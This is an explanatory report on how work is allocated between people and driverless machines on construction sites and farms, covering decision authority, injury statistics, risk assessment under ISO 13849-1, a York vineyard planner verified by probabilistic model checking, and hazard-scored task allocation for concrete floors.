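# Dividing work between people and robots on construction sites and farms: safety, assurance and human control

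## How work is divided between people and robots on construction sites and farms

Task allocation means deciding which person or machine does which task, where and when. Traditionally, a foreman decides this on a construction site, and the grower or a crew leader decides it on a farm. Some sites and farms now use driverless machines and let software make or propose part of the allocation. Safety depends on these decisions because they determine who works near which machine and for how long.

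At a 130-acre factory site in the south-western United States, the San Francisco company Bedrock Robotics fitted excavators with sensors and software, and the machines loaded earth and rock into trucks that people drove. According to ENR's *Bedrock Robotics Excavators Remove 65,000 Cubic Yards of Dirt on Southwest Project*, the drivers pulled up and stopped for their loads as they would have with a person operating the excavator. People still supervised the machines at that stage (Robotics and Automation News, 2025). By August 2026 the company had excavators digging with empty cabs on several American sites. Construction Dive reports that a site manager sets the initial plan and that the machine stops if it detects a person or an object too close.

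Most of the basic terms fit this scene. The excavator is a driverless machine, one that carries out its task without a person at its controls, whether or not someone supervises it. Farms have driverless machines too. *Bobcat trials autonomous skid-steer loader* (The Construction Index, 2026) describes a demonstration in which one cleared turkey manure. The truck driver is an operator, a person who controls a machine's movements directly, on board or remotely. A supervisor watches one or more driverless machines and can stop or redirect them without steering them. *Autonomous Equipment Creeps Even Closer to Conventional Jobsites* (Raczon, 2026) reports that one person supervises three rollers on a new runway in Puerto Rico, though the trade press tends to call this person an operator as well. The site manager who decides that this excavator loads those trucks is the allocator, and software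 can be an allocator too. A reallocation is a change of allocation after work has begun, such as sending one of the trucks to another pile. An exclusion zone is an area that people may not enter while driverless machines work in it.

### Tasks that depend on one another

Tasks are interdependent when one affects how or when another can be done. This may be because they must be done in a certain order, share a space or involve the same load.

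Bricklaying shows how tasks can be linked by their order. Sam, Franz and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Perception of Human-Robot Collaboration among Construction Project Managers*, describe a robot called SAM that lays four bricks in 30 seconds while workers follow behind, finish the mortar joints and load more bricks into its feeder. The workers soon have no joints to finish if the robot stops, and the feeder runs empty if they fall behind. On a farm, a crew cannot start thinning fruit until the sprayer has left the block and the waiting period on the pesticide label has ended. Planning software expresses this kind of order as an inequality. In *A Task Allocation Framework for Human Multi-Robot Collaborative Settings* (2022), a variable P(i,k) equals 1 when task i must come before task k, and a plan is then valid only if i finishes no later than k starts.

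Otherwise unrelated tasks can conflict when they share space. A surveyor setting out a drain takes no part in the loading job but cannot work within reach of the bucket while it swings. In an orchard, a driverless mower and a pruning crew may need the same row on the same morning. The 2022 framework marks pairs of tasks that would bring their workers or machines too close together and does not allow them to run at the same time. Someone has to identify these pairs, which is harder on ground that changes every day than in a workshop.

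With a shared load, a person and a machine hold or move the same object. Sam and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that holds a length of timber in position while a worker fastens it. *Perception-and-action system for humanoid robot task execution in construction* (2026) mentions MULE, a robot that helps workers lift heavy materials, among machines already designed for building work. On a farm, a loader can carry the root ball of a large tree while a worker guides the trunk into the hole. Stopping is not always safe during such tasks. The robot arm does no harm if it stops and keeps its grip on the timber, but if it lets go, the worker is left with the whole weight. Vázquez, Calinescu and Cámara (2022), in *Scheduling of Missions with Constrained Tasks for Heterogeneous Robot Systems*, treat such "joint tasks" separately from ordered ones, although their teams consist only of robots.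 *A Mixed-Integer Linear Programming Formulation for Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2021) extends the idea to teams that include people.

Real jobs combine these links. The truck must be in place before the bucket swings over it, both machines need the same patch of ground, and the load passes from one to the other. The driver's relation to the excavator also changes within minutes. *A multidimensional taxonomy for human-robot interaction in construction* (Rodrigues, Singh and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three roles. A collaborator's actions depend on the robot's, a cooperator works beside the robot on an independent part of the task, and a bystander only shares the space and has to avoid a collision. A driver waiting in the queue is a bystander and becomes a collaborator on pulling up to the pile. A cooperator's work is still interdependent with the robot's in the sense used here,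 because the two share space.

### Ways of allocating

The simplest method is to fix the roles in advance. In *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Lagomarsino, Merlo and colleagues (2025) connect this practice with Fitts' list, which sets out what people and machines each do better. People get the tasks that need judgment or flexibility, and robots get the repetitive, precise or dangerous ones. Fixed roles make a safety analysis fairly easy because the same people work in the same places every day. But they work badly when conditions change, for example when two workers are absent and the ground is too wet for the robot.

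A foreman copes with that much better, because he or she sees who has turned up and what broke overnight, and sends people where they are needed most. But foremen usually don't share their reasons, so nobody else can check them beforehand.

Written rules replace some of this judgment. Lagomarsino and colleagues describe an assembly system that scores a worker's posture and gives the robot priority for a task when the score passes a safe limit. Another system estimates fatigue from the worker's movements, passes tasks to the robot when the worker tires and returns them once the worker has recovered. Optimisation software instead searches the possible allocations for the one that minimises a chosen quantity, which may combine finishing time with strain on the worker's body, as in the vineyard plan in the next section.

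Workers can also decide how to divide the work. In one design, the worker leads and asks for help by speech or text, and the robot carries out a suitable supporting action. Other designs combine the worker's choices with calculation. For instance, if a worker mentions a headache, a language model raises the penalty on any task that would make it worse, so the planning software tends to give that task to the robot.

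Poor task allocation causes everyday problems before it causes dangerous ones. *Understanding and Modeling Perceived Cognitive and Physical Strain Dynamics* (2026), a study of prefabricated construction, lists idle workers, idle robots, overloaded workers and unreliable workflows. These problems are a good reason to reallocate tasks often, and software makes that easy. A foreman might change the plan a few times in a shift, while one parts-picking system in the review by Lagomarsino and colleagues recomputes its plan after every item the worker picks.

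### Decision authority

Decision authority is the right to make, approve or overrule an allocation. Software can have one of four levels of this authority. Suppose a truck breaks down at the second pile and the software calculates that a truck from the first pile should replace it.

| Grade | What happens to the truck | If the foreman does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The software suggests | The foreman reads the proposal and radios the driver | The truck stays |
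| It acts on approval | The foreman presses a button and the software sends the order | The truck stays |
| It acts unless vetoed | The order goes out after a set delay, say 30 seconds | The truck goes |
| It acts alone | The order goes out at once | The truck goes |

The last column matters most on a busy site. If the foreman is on the phone and does not respond, the old allocation stays in force under the first two grades, but a new one takes effect under the other two. A right of veto is also of little use if the delay is too short for the foreman to look up, understand the change and see who is standing where.

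These grades concern how tasks are assigned, not how independently a machine performs them. Rodrigues and colleagues found scales of robot autonomy with two to ten levels, and adopted four levels that include remote control and full autonomy. Bedrock's excavator ranks high on such a scale, but a site manager sets its plan. In ride-hailing, by contrast, software assigns the trips and people drive. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) addresses authority more directly by examining which requirements for such teams belong to work led by the person, by the robot or by both together.

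Overruling an allocation also differs from stopping a machine. An emergency stop halts the excavator, but the truck driver still has an order to go to the second pile, and the software may already have assigned the unfinished digging to another machine.

### Why sites and fields differ from factories

Factory robots commonly perform a standard sequence of tasks in a fixed cell. Ali Pour, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *CORNAV* that on a building site, half-built structures, stacked materials and fresh concrete alter the routes and put earlier maps out of date. Managers also set up temporary work zones and exclusion zones that may change during the day. Their navigation system, CORNAV, takes these zones from the site's existing drawings and work schedules. Because a schedule can label a dangerous activity as minor, a language model also compares the notes for each such zone with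 a set of safety rules and closes the zone if necessary. In tests on sensor data recorded in an office and on a real construction site, using the schedule eliminated all planned routes through forbidden zones. The result supports tying a robot's movements to the site's own plans, though the tests used recorded data and the system plans routes rather than assigning tasks.

Prefabrication, where workers build components in a hall and trucks take them to the site, lies between the two. The hall has controlled workspaces and repeated tasks, so results from it may not hold outdoors. Sam and colleagues list weather and dust among the reasons robots have been slow to reach open sites. Both can degrade the cameras and laser scanners that a machine needs to detect people. Slopes lengthen stopping distances and can tip a machine over. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National Census of Fatal Occupational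 Injuries in 2024* (2026) counts 98 American workers who died that year when vehicles overturned off the road.

On farms, crops can hide people, so a picker crouching behind leaves may come into a camera's view only when the machine is already close. In *Human–robot collaboration systems in agricultural tasks*, Adamides and Edan (2023) attribute the limited use of agricultural robots to the complex and unstructured farm environment, and propose having robots collaborate with people to overcome this. They found 27 such projects over 21 years, mostly in harvesting and spraying.

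The work is also organised differently, with several crews working at once around the same building, often for different subcontractors. One firm may own the excavator, another its software, and a third may employ the truck driver, so there may be no single employer who sees every change of assignment. Farms hire seasonal crews, and some of these workers first encounter a machine on the first morning of the harvest. Even for people who know the industry, a machine's behaviour is hard to interpret. When Sam and colleagues showed construction managers a video of the bricklaying robot, 57% could not tell whether it took its surroundings into account before it moved.

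### Injuries and deaths

Construction and farming were among the most dangerous industries before driverless machines arrived, and they still are. The American death counts in the table come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Fatal work injuries declined in 2024* (2026), and the death rates come from Construction Dive's report on the same census. The non-fatal rates come from the Bureau's *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2026). The figures for Great Britain come from *Work-related fatal injuries in Great Britain, 2026* (2026), published by the Health and Safety Executive, the national regulator.

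| | Construction | Agriculture, forestry and fishing | All industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| US deaths, 2024 | 1,034 | 475 | 5,070 |
| US deaths per 100,000 full-time workers, 2024 | 9.2 | 20.9 | 3.3 |
| US non-fatal injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers, 2025 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 2.3 (private industry) |
| British deaths, year to March 2026 (provisional) | 25 | 22 | 126 |
| British death rate against the average, five years to March 2026 | about 5 times | 21 times | 1 |

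The American figures for agriculture include hunting. The non-fatal rates leave out farms with fewer than 11 employees and depend on what employers record. By these rates, American construction (2.0) looks safer than manufacturing (2.5), although nearly three times as many workers died in construction as in manufacturing in 2024.

Driverless machines are relevant to only some of these deaths. Falls, slips and trips killed 389 of the 1,034 American construction workers, and falls from a height account for more than half of construction deaths in Britain. Removing the driver from an excavator does not protect a worker on a scaffold. Moving vehicles cause a larger share of deaths on farms. In Britain, being struck by one accounted for 23% of worker deaths in agriculture, forestry and fishing over the five years, compared with 17% across all industries. The releases do not report driverless machines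 separately, so they provide a baseline but cannot show whether these machines have made the work safer.

### Hazard, risk and the evidence for safety

A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as a moving bucket or ultraviolet light, whether or not anyone is near it. Risk combines the likelihood of that harm with its severity. A swinging bucket poses almost no risk over an empty pit but a serious risk beside a surveyor.

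A safety function, such as an excavator's automatic stop, is one whose failure would raise risk. How much safety depends on the stop varies with the layout of the work. Boris Sofman, Bedrock's chief executive, told ENR that geofencing, a virtual boundary around the machine's working area, prevents encounters with people on site. Kevin Peterson, the company's technology chief, later said that the machines "operate around people" and must react when water trucks drive up (Oitzman, 2026, *Bedrock Robotics' first operator-free excavator deployments take off*). The automatic stop is a second line of defence if people stay outside the boundary, but it may be the main one if they come and go.

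A performance level is a standard grade of how reliably a safety function must work. ISO 13849-1, the general international standard for machine controls, has five levels, from a to e. At level c the function may fail dangerously fewer than three times in a million hours of operation, at level d fewer than once, and at level e fewer than once in ten million hours. Earthmoving and farm machinery have their own standards with similar grades. To find the level a machine needs, an engineer rates how severe the injury could be, how often or how long people face the hazard, and whether they could get out of the way. The grade covers failures of the control system. A camera that is working perfectly may still miss a kneeling person in a cloud of dust, and engineers need other tests for that kind of error.

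A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place. For the excavator, the claim might be that nobody on foot comes within reach of the moving bucket, and the evidence might be site rules, training records and tests of the automatic stop. A later section on robots among fruit pickers shows how engineers build a safety case.

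### What a reallocation does to a risk assessment

Suppose the assessment for the loading job assumes that drivers stay in their cabs and people on foot come near the excavator only a few times a week. An injury could be severe, but people rarely face the hazard and have some chance of stepping clear. Under the chart in ISO 13849-1, that combination requires level c, so the manufacturer builds the automatic stop to that level.

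At eleven o'clock a truck breaks down. The allocator, whether a foreman or a program, reassigns the truck's driver to check the depth of the cut on foot beside the excavator. The change makes sense for the schedule, because the driver was idle and the checking was late. The bucket, the sensors and the automatic stop still work as they did at ten o'clock, but the assessment no longer describes the job, because a person now faces the hazard for hours at a time. Under the chart, the job now requires level d, or level e if noise and dust leave little chance of escape. A function at the bottom of level c can fail dangerously about three times as often as level d permits and thirty times as often as level e permits.

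A reallocation can have the same effect without bringing anyone closer to the bucket. If the supervisor takes over a sick driver's truck, nobody is watching the excavator. The 2022 framework does not allow the same person to both carry out a task and supervise it. A planner that left out supervision would treat the supervisor as available for other work. The machine's mode of operation also matters. EU-OSHA, the European Union's agency for safety at work, describes a retrofitted excavator that digs trenches either driverless or with a person supervising from the cab. That person is well placed to notice trouble but could be hurt if the machine overturns.

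One remedy is to assess every permitted allocation in advance and bar the allocator from using any others. The number of allocations grows quickly, however. If any of four people or machines could do each of five tasks, there are 4⁵, or 1,024, possible allocations, even before considering the order of the work. The alternative is to reassess the risk at each change. This takes time, which a foreman may not want to spend while a truck sits idle, and software can assess only the dangers that someone has specified.

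The nine cases below include planning methods, working machines, experiments and laws. The same three questions apply to each. Who assigns the tasks? What keeps people safe, including after the assignment changes? Who can overrule an assignment, and how fast?

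## A vineyard plan for two workers and two robots

Planning software can treat task allocation as constrained optimisation, searching the plans that satisfy a set of rules for those with the best scores. *Adaptive Human-Robot Collaborative Missions using Hybrid Task Planning* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to a vineyard in Portugal. The planner, developed at the University of York, works out what two workers and two robots should do, where and in what order. It also calculates the probability that they will finish the work and changes the plan if something goes wrong.

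The vineyard belongs to Quinta do Crasto, a wine estate in the Douro valley. People harvest the grapes, because picking takes dexterity. Robots monitor the health of the vines, including in remote parts that are tiring for people to reach. Both people and robots can photograph leaves and send the pictures to a central unit to identify a vine's variety. Identifying varieties is a real problem at the estate. According to Quinta do Crasto, growers a century ago planted almost any varieties they had available, and 54 have been found so far in one old plot of 4.7 hectares.

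The mission is a test problem that combines three real jobs, which would rarely fall on the same day. Leaf identification takes place between June and August, while the Douro harvest usually starts around September.

### Places, tasks and rules

The planner's map has nine locations, l1 to l9. The four agents, workers w1 and w2 and robots r1 and r2, all start at l1. They can move only to an adjacent location, and each move costs 1 unit. There are ten tasks.

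| Task | Locations | Worker | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest (4 tasks) | l4, l7 and two at l6 | cost 3, success 1.00 | cannot do it |
| Monitor (3 tasks) | l5 and two at l8 | does not do it | cost 1, success 0.99 |
| Identify (3 tasks) | l4, l7 and l9 | cost 5, success 0.99 | cost 1, success 0.97 |

Cost measures fatigue in a worker and battery use in a robot, both on a scale from 1 to 5. The success figure is the probability that a single attempt works. An identification can fail because the connection drops, the hardware breaks or the picture is too poor. A worker can then try again up to 5 times, and a robot up to 10 times.

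A plan lists each agent's actions in order, and every action is either a move or a task. The plan must satisfy six constraints.

| Constraint | Meaning |
|---|---|
| C1 | An agent can travel between two locations only if there is a path. |
| C2 | An agent must be at the start of a path to travel along it. |
| C3 | No more than one agent may occupy a location at any time. |
| C4 | An agent may receive a task only if its success probability is at least γ (0.5 in the vineyard). |
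| C5 | The agents must complete all the tasks. |
| C6 | The whole mission must succeed with a probability of at least 0.95. |

Among the plans that pass, the planner has two objectives: the lowest expected cost (O1) and the highest probability of success (O2).

C3 is the only explicit rule about physical safety. It covers tasks that conflict because they share space, but no constraint requires one task to come before another. C3 also rules out any job that needs two agents in one place, such as carrying a full crate together. KANOA, the robot-only planner that Vázquez and colleagues published in 2022, handled both ordered and joint tasks.

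### What a second attempt is worth

The three identification tasks involve a trade-off between cost and the probability of success. If a robot tries each task once, the probability that all three succeed is 0.97³, or 0.913, which is below the required 0.95. A worker would raise it to 0.99³, or 0.970, but at a cost of 5 per task.

Now suppose the robot may retry each task once. It fails a task only if both attempts fail, with probability 0.03 × 0.03, or 0.0009. Each task then succeeds with probability 0.9991, and all three succeed with probability 0.997. The robot needs a second attempt only 3% of the time, so the expected number of attempts per task rises from 1 to about 1.03.

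| Who identifies the vines | Probability that all three succeed | Expected cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Robot, one attempt | 0.913 | 1 |
| Worker, one attempt | 0.970 | 5 |
| Robot, one retry allowed | 0.997 | about 1.03 |

The robot with a retry is both cheaper and more reliable than the worker, so on these figures there is no reason to choose the worker. One plan dominates another in this way if it is at least as good on both cost and probability of success, and better on at least one. The plans that no other plan dominates form the Pareto set. Within this set, a grower can get a higher probability of success only by accepting a higher cost.

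### From a first plan to a set of trade-offs

Engineers first write the locations, tasks, agents, costs and probabilities into a file, with advice from people who know the work. The software translates the file into PDDL, a standard language for planning problems, and passes it to an existing planner, ENHSP. The planner looks for a sequence of actions that completes every task under C1 to C5 with the least travel. This step ignores uncertainty.

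In the resulting plan, worker 2 goes to l4 to harvest and to photograph leaves, then does the same at l7. The worker then passes through l8, photographs leaves at l9 and finishes with the two harvesting tasks at l6. Robot 1 travels through l4 to monitor vines at l5 and then at l8. Worker 1 and robot 2 stay at the start.

If nothing fails, this plan costs 38 units: 8 for moves, 12 for harvesting, 15 for identification and 3 for monitoring. Worker 2 accounts for 32 units, including all three identification tasks at 5 each. A robot with one retry could do these tasks more reliably for about 1.03 each. Robot 1 already passes through l4, so it could take the photographs there without extra travel and save about 4 units. The first step does not account for this saving because it counts only the distance travelled.

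The software next adds the success probabilities, the task costs and a limit on how many times an agent may try each task before giving up. It keeps the allocation and order of the work fixed and chooses only these limits. Seven tasks allow up to five attempts and three allow up to ten, which gives about 78 million combinations. A genetic algorithm searches them by testing a group of candidates, keeping the better ones and recombining or slightly altering them. In the vineyard example, it made 200 evaluations and found 25 combinations on the Pareto front, in five clusters.

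One of these plans has a success probability of 0.98 and an expected cost of 37.81. It allows a single attempt at the photographs at l4 and l7 and two at l9. The two single attempts account for nearly all the risk, since 0.99 × 0.99 is about 0.98. (The published code counts the first attempt towards the limit, so a limit of 2 there means one retry.)

The expected cost is below the 38 units of a day without failures because an agent that runs out of attempts stops, and the model adds no cost for the unfinished work. A plan can therefore have a lower expected cost because its agents stop sooner. With the paper's costs, the choice of attempt limits changes the expected cost by at most about half a unit. Giving the photographs at l4 to the robot would reduce it by roughly eight times as much, but that change is no longer possible at this stage.

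### Checking a plan with probabilistic model checking

The software uses probabilistic model checking to calculate each candidate's expected cost and probability of success. As Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker explain in *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025), the user states a requirement in a formal language and an algorithm checks it against a model of a system that involves chance. Engineers have used the method on network protocols, pacemakers and an airbag system.

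The York planner's model is a Markov chain, which consists of states and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. For example, a robot may be allowed two attempts at a photograph. From the starting state it moves to "done" with probability 0.97 and to "failed once" with probability 0.03. From "failed once" it again has a 0.97 chance of reaching "done". The checker adds the probabilities of the two routes to get the overall chance of reaching "done", which is 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.9991.

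The full model does the same for every action in the plan. C6 becomes the query P≥0.95 [F "success"], which is true if the probability of eventually reaching the state "success" is at least 0.95. A simulation would estimate this probability by running the model many times. The study calls a plan "verified" because the checker instead calculates the probability from all the routes.

Every extra agent, task or retry multiplies the number of states the checker has to process, which computer scientists call the state explosion problem. Leaving open who does which task makes the problem worse and turns the model into a Markov decision process, a Markov chain with choices. The York planner avoids most of this by allocating the tasks first, so the checker only has to process one list of actions per agent. In the smallest test problem, this reduced the model from 35,081 states to 14.

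### What happens when something changes

During the work, the software checks whether a task has failed, an agent's success probability has changed, or someone has changed the required success probability of the mission or the minimum probability for an assignment (γ). If the current plan still meets the requirements, the software keeps it. Otherwise, it adapts in one of three ways.

- It switches to another plan in the verified set that matches the work done so far.
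- It keeps the allocation but searches for new attempt limits and checks them again.
- It starts again from the beginning and may give tasks to different agents.

All the plans in the verified set share one allocation, so only the last of these can change the allocation. The software can handle one change in the time it takes to complete one action. Any plan it produces is guaranteed to meet the stated requirements, but there may be no such plan, for instance if the required probability is too high.

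The study shows all three responses in one run. Worker 2 fails the harvesting task at l4 and tries again, which the plan already allows. When the second try also fails, the software switches to a plan that allows another retry. At time 11 the worker is getting tired, and the probability of a successful identification at l9 drops to 0.89. The software keeps the worker on the task and recalculates the attempt limits. At time 13 someone raises γ to 0.9. Worker 2 no longer qualifies for that task, so the software makes a new plan from scratch.

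The worker lost the task only after the threshold changed, not through tiredness alone. A rise in the worker's fatigue cost would not have triggered anything, because the software does not monitor cost.

### Test results and running times

The researchers compared the planner with a full Markov decision process, which considers every possible allocation and so can find the best one. They ran each problem 30 times on a computer with 8 GB of memory and averaged the times. The York planner's times include both the first plan and the search.

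| Problem | States, full model | Time, full model | States, York planner | Time, York planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 worker, 1 robot, 3 tasks | 35,081 | 197 s | 14 | 104 s |
| 1 worker, 1 robot, 2 tasks | 134,581 | 129 s | 36 | 106 s |
| 2 workers, 2 robots, 3 tasks | 270,100,547 | no answer in time | 398 | 885 s |
| 2 workers, 2 robots, 10 tasks (the vineyard) | out of memory | none | 1,825,976 | 130 s |

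The York planner solved the two larger problems, which the full model could not. On the two small ones it was faster, but its plans were worse. It gave all the work to a robot at the start, while the full model also found plans that used the worker. Vázquez and colleagues acknowledge that problems this small do not benefit from their method. For the larger ones, nobody knows how far the plans fall short of the best possible, because there were no optimal plans to compare them with. The evaluation did not compare the planner with another of the same hybrid type or with an experienced crew leader.

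In further tests, four agents had 10 to 13 tasks at random locations, and the search used a larger group of candidates. The typical search time rose from about 80 minutes for 10 tasks to 6 hours for 11, 20 hours for 12 and four days for 13. A grower could prepare a ten-task plan the evening before, but a real vineyard has far more than 13 tasks. Adding agents increased the search time much less, from 8 minutes with two agents to about 15 with six, and the planner still gave every task to one worker and one robot.

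The planner's running times also limit how quickly it can adapt. Switching to a stored plan requires no new search. If the planner keeps the allocation and recalculates the attempt limits, it skips only the first planning step, which took 2 of the 130 seconds in the vineyard problem. The search may be shorter late in a mission, when less work is left to plan.

All of these results come from software. The researchers tested the adaptations by introducing changes into simulated missions, and no worker or robot carried out a plan in a real vineyard.

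### What the guarantee covers

Under C6, a mission succeeds when the agents complete their tasks, so a success probability of 0.95 does not measure the risk of injury. A mission in which a robot ran into a worker would still count as a success if the agents finished the photographs. The York model does not include collisions, though the same technique can estimate their probability, as a later section on fruit pickers shows.

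Even for the completion of tasks, the figure depends on the assumption that every attempt is independent of the one before. That is reasonable for a blurred picture, but a robot with a broken camera will fail the second time too. Suppose that 2 of the 3 percentage points of failure come from faults that persist between attempts. Retries then can't raise the probability of completing a task above 0.98. The probability of completing all three tasks is at most about 0.941, which is below the requirement, compared with 0.997 under the planner's assumption.

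The harvesting figure has a similar problem. The study gives workers a success probability of 1.00 for harvesting, but its demonstration begins with a worker failing at it twice, which is impossible under the model. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe "uncertain" Markov models for cases in which nobody knows the probabilities exactly, and these would suit a vineyard better than models with fixed probabilities.

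The treatment of fatigue is also crude. The paper describes harvesting as extremely arduous but gives it a fatigue value of 3, while photographing leaves gets 5. These values stay the same however long the person has been working. The planner also adds fatigue to battery use, so one unit of a worker's fatigue counts the same as one unit of a robot's battery. It minimises the total regardless of how the work is shared, so worker 2 can end up with 32 of 38 units while worker 1 stands at l1.

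Other planners, like the fatigue-tracking system in the previous section, model fatigue as building up and passing. Another planner in the review by Lagomarsino and colleagues represents fatigue by six values based on the worker's joints and gives the more demanding tasks to the robot. *Understanding and Modeling Perceived Cognitive and Physical Strain Dynamics* also surveys planners that account for mental effort and posture. Vázquez and colleagues plan to add fatigue levels based on live feedback. The cost could also include danger, as it does in the construction study in the next section.

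C3, the rule that keeps agents apart, applies to locations on a map, which have no stated size in metres. Two agents may be in neighbouring locations, so a robot can work right beside a picker. The published planning file also marks a location as empty whenever an agent leaves it, even if others are still there. All four agents start at l1, so once worker 2 has left, the planner would let worker 2 return while the other three are still present. The vineyard plan never sends anyone back to l1, but another plan might.

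Retries can also put a worker and a robot in the same place at the same time. In the first plan, worker 2 leaves l4 before robot 1 passes through, but a second attempt at a harvesting task would keep the worker there longer. The Markov chain tracks how far each agent has got and how often it has tried a task, but not where anyone is, so the model checker cannot detect that the two might meet. Keeping them apart depends on the robot waiting until the worker has moved on, and on a safety function that stops the robot if it does not wait.

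All of this assumes that people follow the plan. A picker who walks back for a forgotten pair of shears breaks C3, and the planner cannot detect this. *Maximal Adaptation, Minimal Guidance* (Gitelson, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that people pursue their own goals, which are unknown to the robot. The robot adjusts to what people do and asks for cooperation only when it could not otherwise make progress. The method still formally guarantees that the robot will complete its task, so such a guarantee does not have to depend on people following a set plan. The tests used a robot arm that moves blocks and a cooking video game, so this method, too, was tested in settings quite different from a vineyard.

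### Where a worker could refuse or change a task

Workers can object to a task most easily before the work starts. The engineers' file lists the tasks each worker can do, and a worker could ask the engineers to remove one. The planner would then have to assign that task to someone else.

Once the mission is running, the planner has no input for a worker's refusal to do a task. If the software recorded the refusal as a failed task, it would first send the same worker to try again, because every plan in the verified set has the same allocation. Someone could instead force a new plan by setting the worker's success probability for that task to zero, but this would record the worker as unable to do the task when they were unwilling. The new plan could also take several minutes to compute. The full ten-task problem took about two minutes in one set of tests and 14 minutes in another with a more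 thorough search.

Nobody has to approve the new plan either. The published algorithm selects a replacement and puts it into effect, which is the highest of the four grades of decision authority in the previous section. Vázquez and colleagues leave to future work the right to reject a plan.

The vineyard is one of six pilots in AI4Work, a project with more ambitious aims that the European Union funds until 31 December 2026. *AI4Work*, from the Italian research institute Fondazione Bruno Kessler, a project partner, lists helping users to understand and modify plans among the objectives. A progress report, CORDIS's *Human-centric Digital Twin Approaches to Trustworthy AI and Robotics*, describes planning that accounts for workers' preferences as well as their workload. The partners intended to evaluate prototypes in the pilots by the end of 2025.

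A planner for another vineyard already lets people change how the work is divided. Dalmasso, Garcia-Ruiz and colleagues describe it in *Human-robot harvesting plan negotiation*, using a map of a table-grape vineyard near Aprilia in Italy. The robot proposes which bunches it will pick and which the person will pick. The person can accept, ask for a different division or draw a new one on the map, which the robot always accepts. The two then agree on their routes in the same way, and the person can still go back and change who picks what.

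Twenty-one students and professors of agronomy tried the system remotely. Of these, 29% accepted the first proposal, 33% drew their own division and the rest asked for another proposal. One group learned that the robot was 95% accurate at recognising both good and bad bunches, and nobody in it accepted the first proposal. In another group, which learned that the robot was only 70% accurate on bad bunches, just over half accepted. Each group had only seven people, so this surprising result may be due to chance.

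Those who drew their own division generally rated it above the robot's on almost every quality, including fairness and efficiency. The researchers tried to explain the choices with three formulas, based on an equal split of the work, the amount the robot would do and the distance the person would walk, but none fitted. This is a problem for any planner that represents a worker's interests by a single number, since even people who know the work may care about something that number leaves out.

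*Negotiation of assignation plans in human-robot team task scheduling* (2025) describes a form of this bargaining that, like the York method, uses PDDL. It weighs the person's effort, the robot's effort and the success of the task. The person and the robot take turns making offers, and the robot gradually makes concessions. The person can state preferences in ordinary language, which a language model interprets. A similar exchange could take place in the York planner before the model checker runs, so that the checker would verify a division of work the worker had already accepted.

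## Danger scores in the division of construction work

The York planner counts a worker's fatigue against a plan but does not measure danger. *A Study of Human-Robot Collaborative Construction Task Allocation Problem* (Wang, Mao and Wang, 2025) presents a method, developed at Chongqing University, for deciding whether a worker or a robot should do each step of laying a concrete floor. The method picks the plan with the lowest danger score among those that cost no more than doing everything by hand. The same three researchers continue the work in *Enhancing Construction Safety through Hazard-Aware Human-Robot Task Allocation* (2026), a journal paper listed by Hong Kong Polytechnic University. Its test job is a high-precision floor on a standard storey.

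### Splitting the job into steps

The researchers in the 2025 study used building manuals and site visits to divide the job into steps, from preparing the site to grinding the surface. They then looked at which robots were on the market and what these could do. The candidates were four machines for placing, leveling, troweling and polishing concrete, all from the Chinese company Bright Dream Robotics. A step with no suitable robot stays with a worker. For each of the other steps, the program tries both options, recording a worker as 0 and a robot as 1.

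The study has no code for a step that a worker and a robot share, although it notes that the robots still need workers' help. The 2026 paper adds criteria for judging which parts of a job suit collaboration.

In *Assessment of Automation Potential for On-Site Construction Tasks*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) scored 45 tasks for their suitability for robots, based on strain to the body, safety risk, complexity, and lighting and ground conditions. Skimming a floor was the best candidate, and welding reinforcement cages, which workers often do on bare earth, was the worst. They also matched the tasks with 101 robots on the Chinese market and found that 53 do work that is relatively easy to automate but below average for danger and strain. A planner that chooses among existing robots cannot take people out of a dangerous job if nobody sells a robot for it.

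### Listing the hazardous events

Wang and colleagues listed hazardous events for each step of the manual job, drawing on accident cases, technical rules and conversations with safety officers and managers. They made a separate list for each robot, based on ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, and on how builders use these machines.

| Step | Events listed for manual work | Example | Who does it in the chosen plan |
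|---|---|---|---|
| Pouring | 6 | the placing machine tips over in a strong wind | placing robot |
| Vibrating | 3 | the operator has no insulated gloves or shoes | placing robot |
| Paving | 1 | a worker slips on the wet surface | worker 3 |
| Scraping level | 2 | long periods of bending injure a worker's back | trowelling robot |
| Compacting and grinding | 1 | a badly maintained machine injures a worker | worker 4 |

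Workers 1 and 2 prepare the site and transport the concrete. The levelling and polishing robots get no work.

The plan closely follows the length of the lists. It assigns every step with two or more events to a robot and both steps with a single event to a worker. The placing robot has one listed event and the trowelling robot has two, while the two unused robots have three each. Pouring may well be more dangerous than paving, but the text does not explain how several events combine into one score for a step. If the method adds them, describing one danger as two events raises a step's score without any change in the work.

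The lists also differ in scope. Those for manual pouring include a machine tipping over and a worker standing in front of a blocked pump pipe. A robotic placing machine could presumably tip over or block too, but its only listed event is a loss of control that leaves workers with bumps and bruises. *Safety risk factors in the use of construction robots*, a study based on expert workshops, identified 59 risk factors and traced most of them to the work environment, including badly designed work and procedures.

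### Scoring the events

Each event's danger score is the product of ratings for its likelihood, people's exposure to it and its consequences. The method comes from *Practical Risk Analysis for Safety Management* (Kinney and Wiruth, 1976), which followed work on explosives for the US Navy.

| Factor | Some values on the 1976 scale |
|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.5 very unlikely; 1 remotely possible; 3 unusual but possible; 10 might well be expected |
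| Exposure | 1 a few times a year; 3 weekly; 6 daily; 10 continuous |
| Consequence | 1 first aid; 7 serious injury; 15 a death; 100 many deaths |

A score above 70 means the danger needs correcting, and managers should consider stopping the work if the score is above 400. Kinney and Wiruth describe the values as "arbitrarily chosen" but consistent with one another, so a score of 100 does not mean twice as many injuries as a score of 50.

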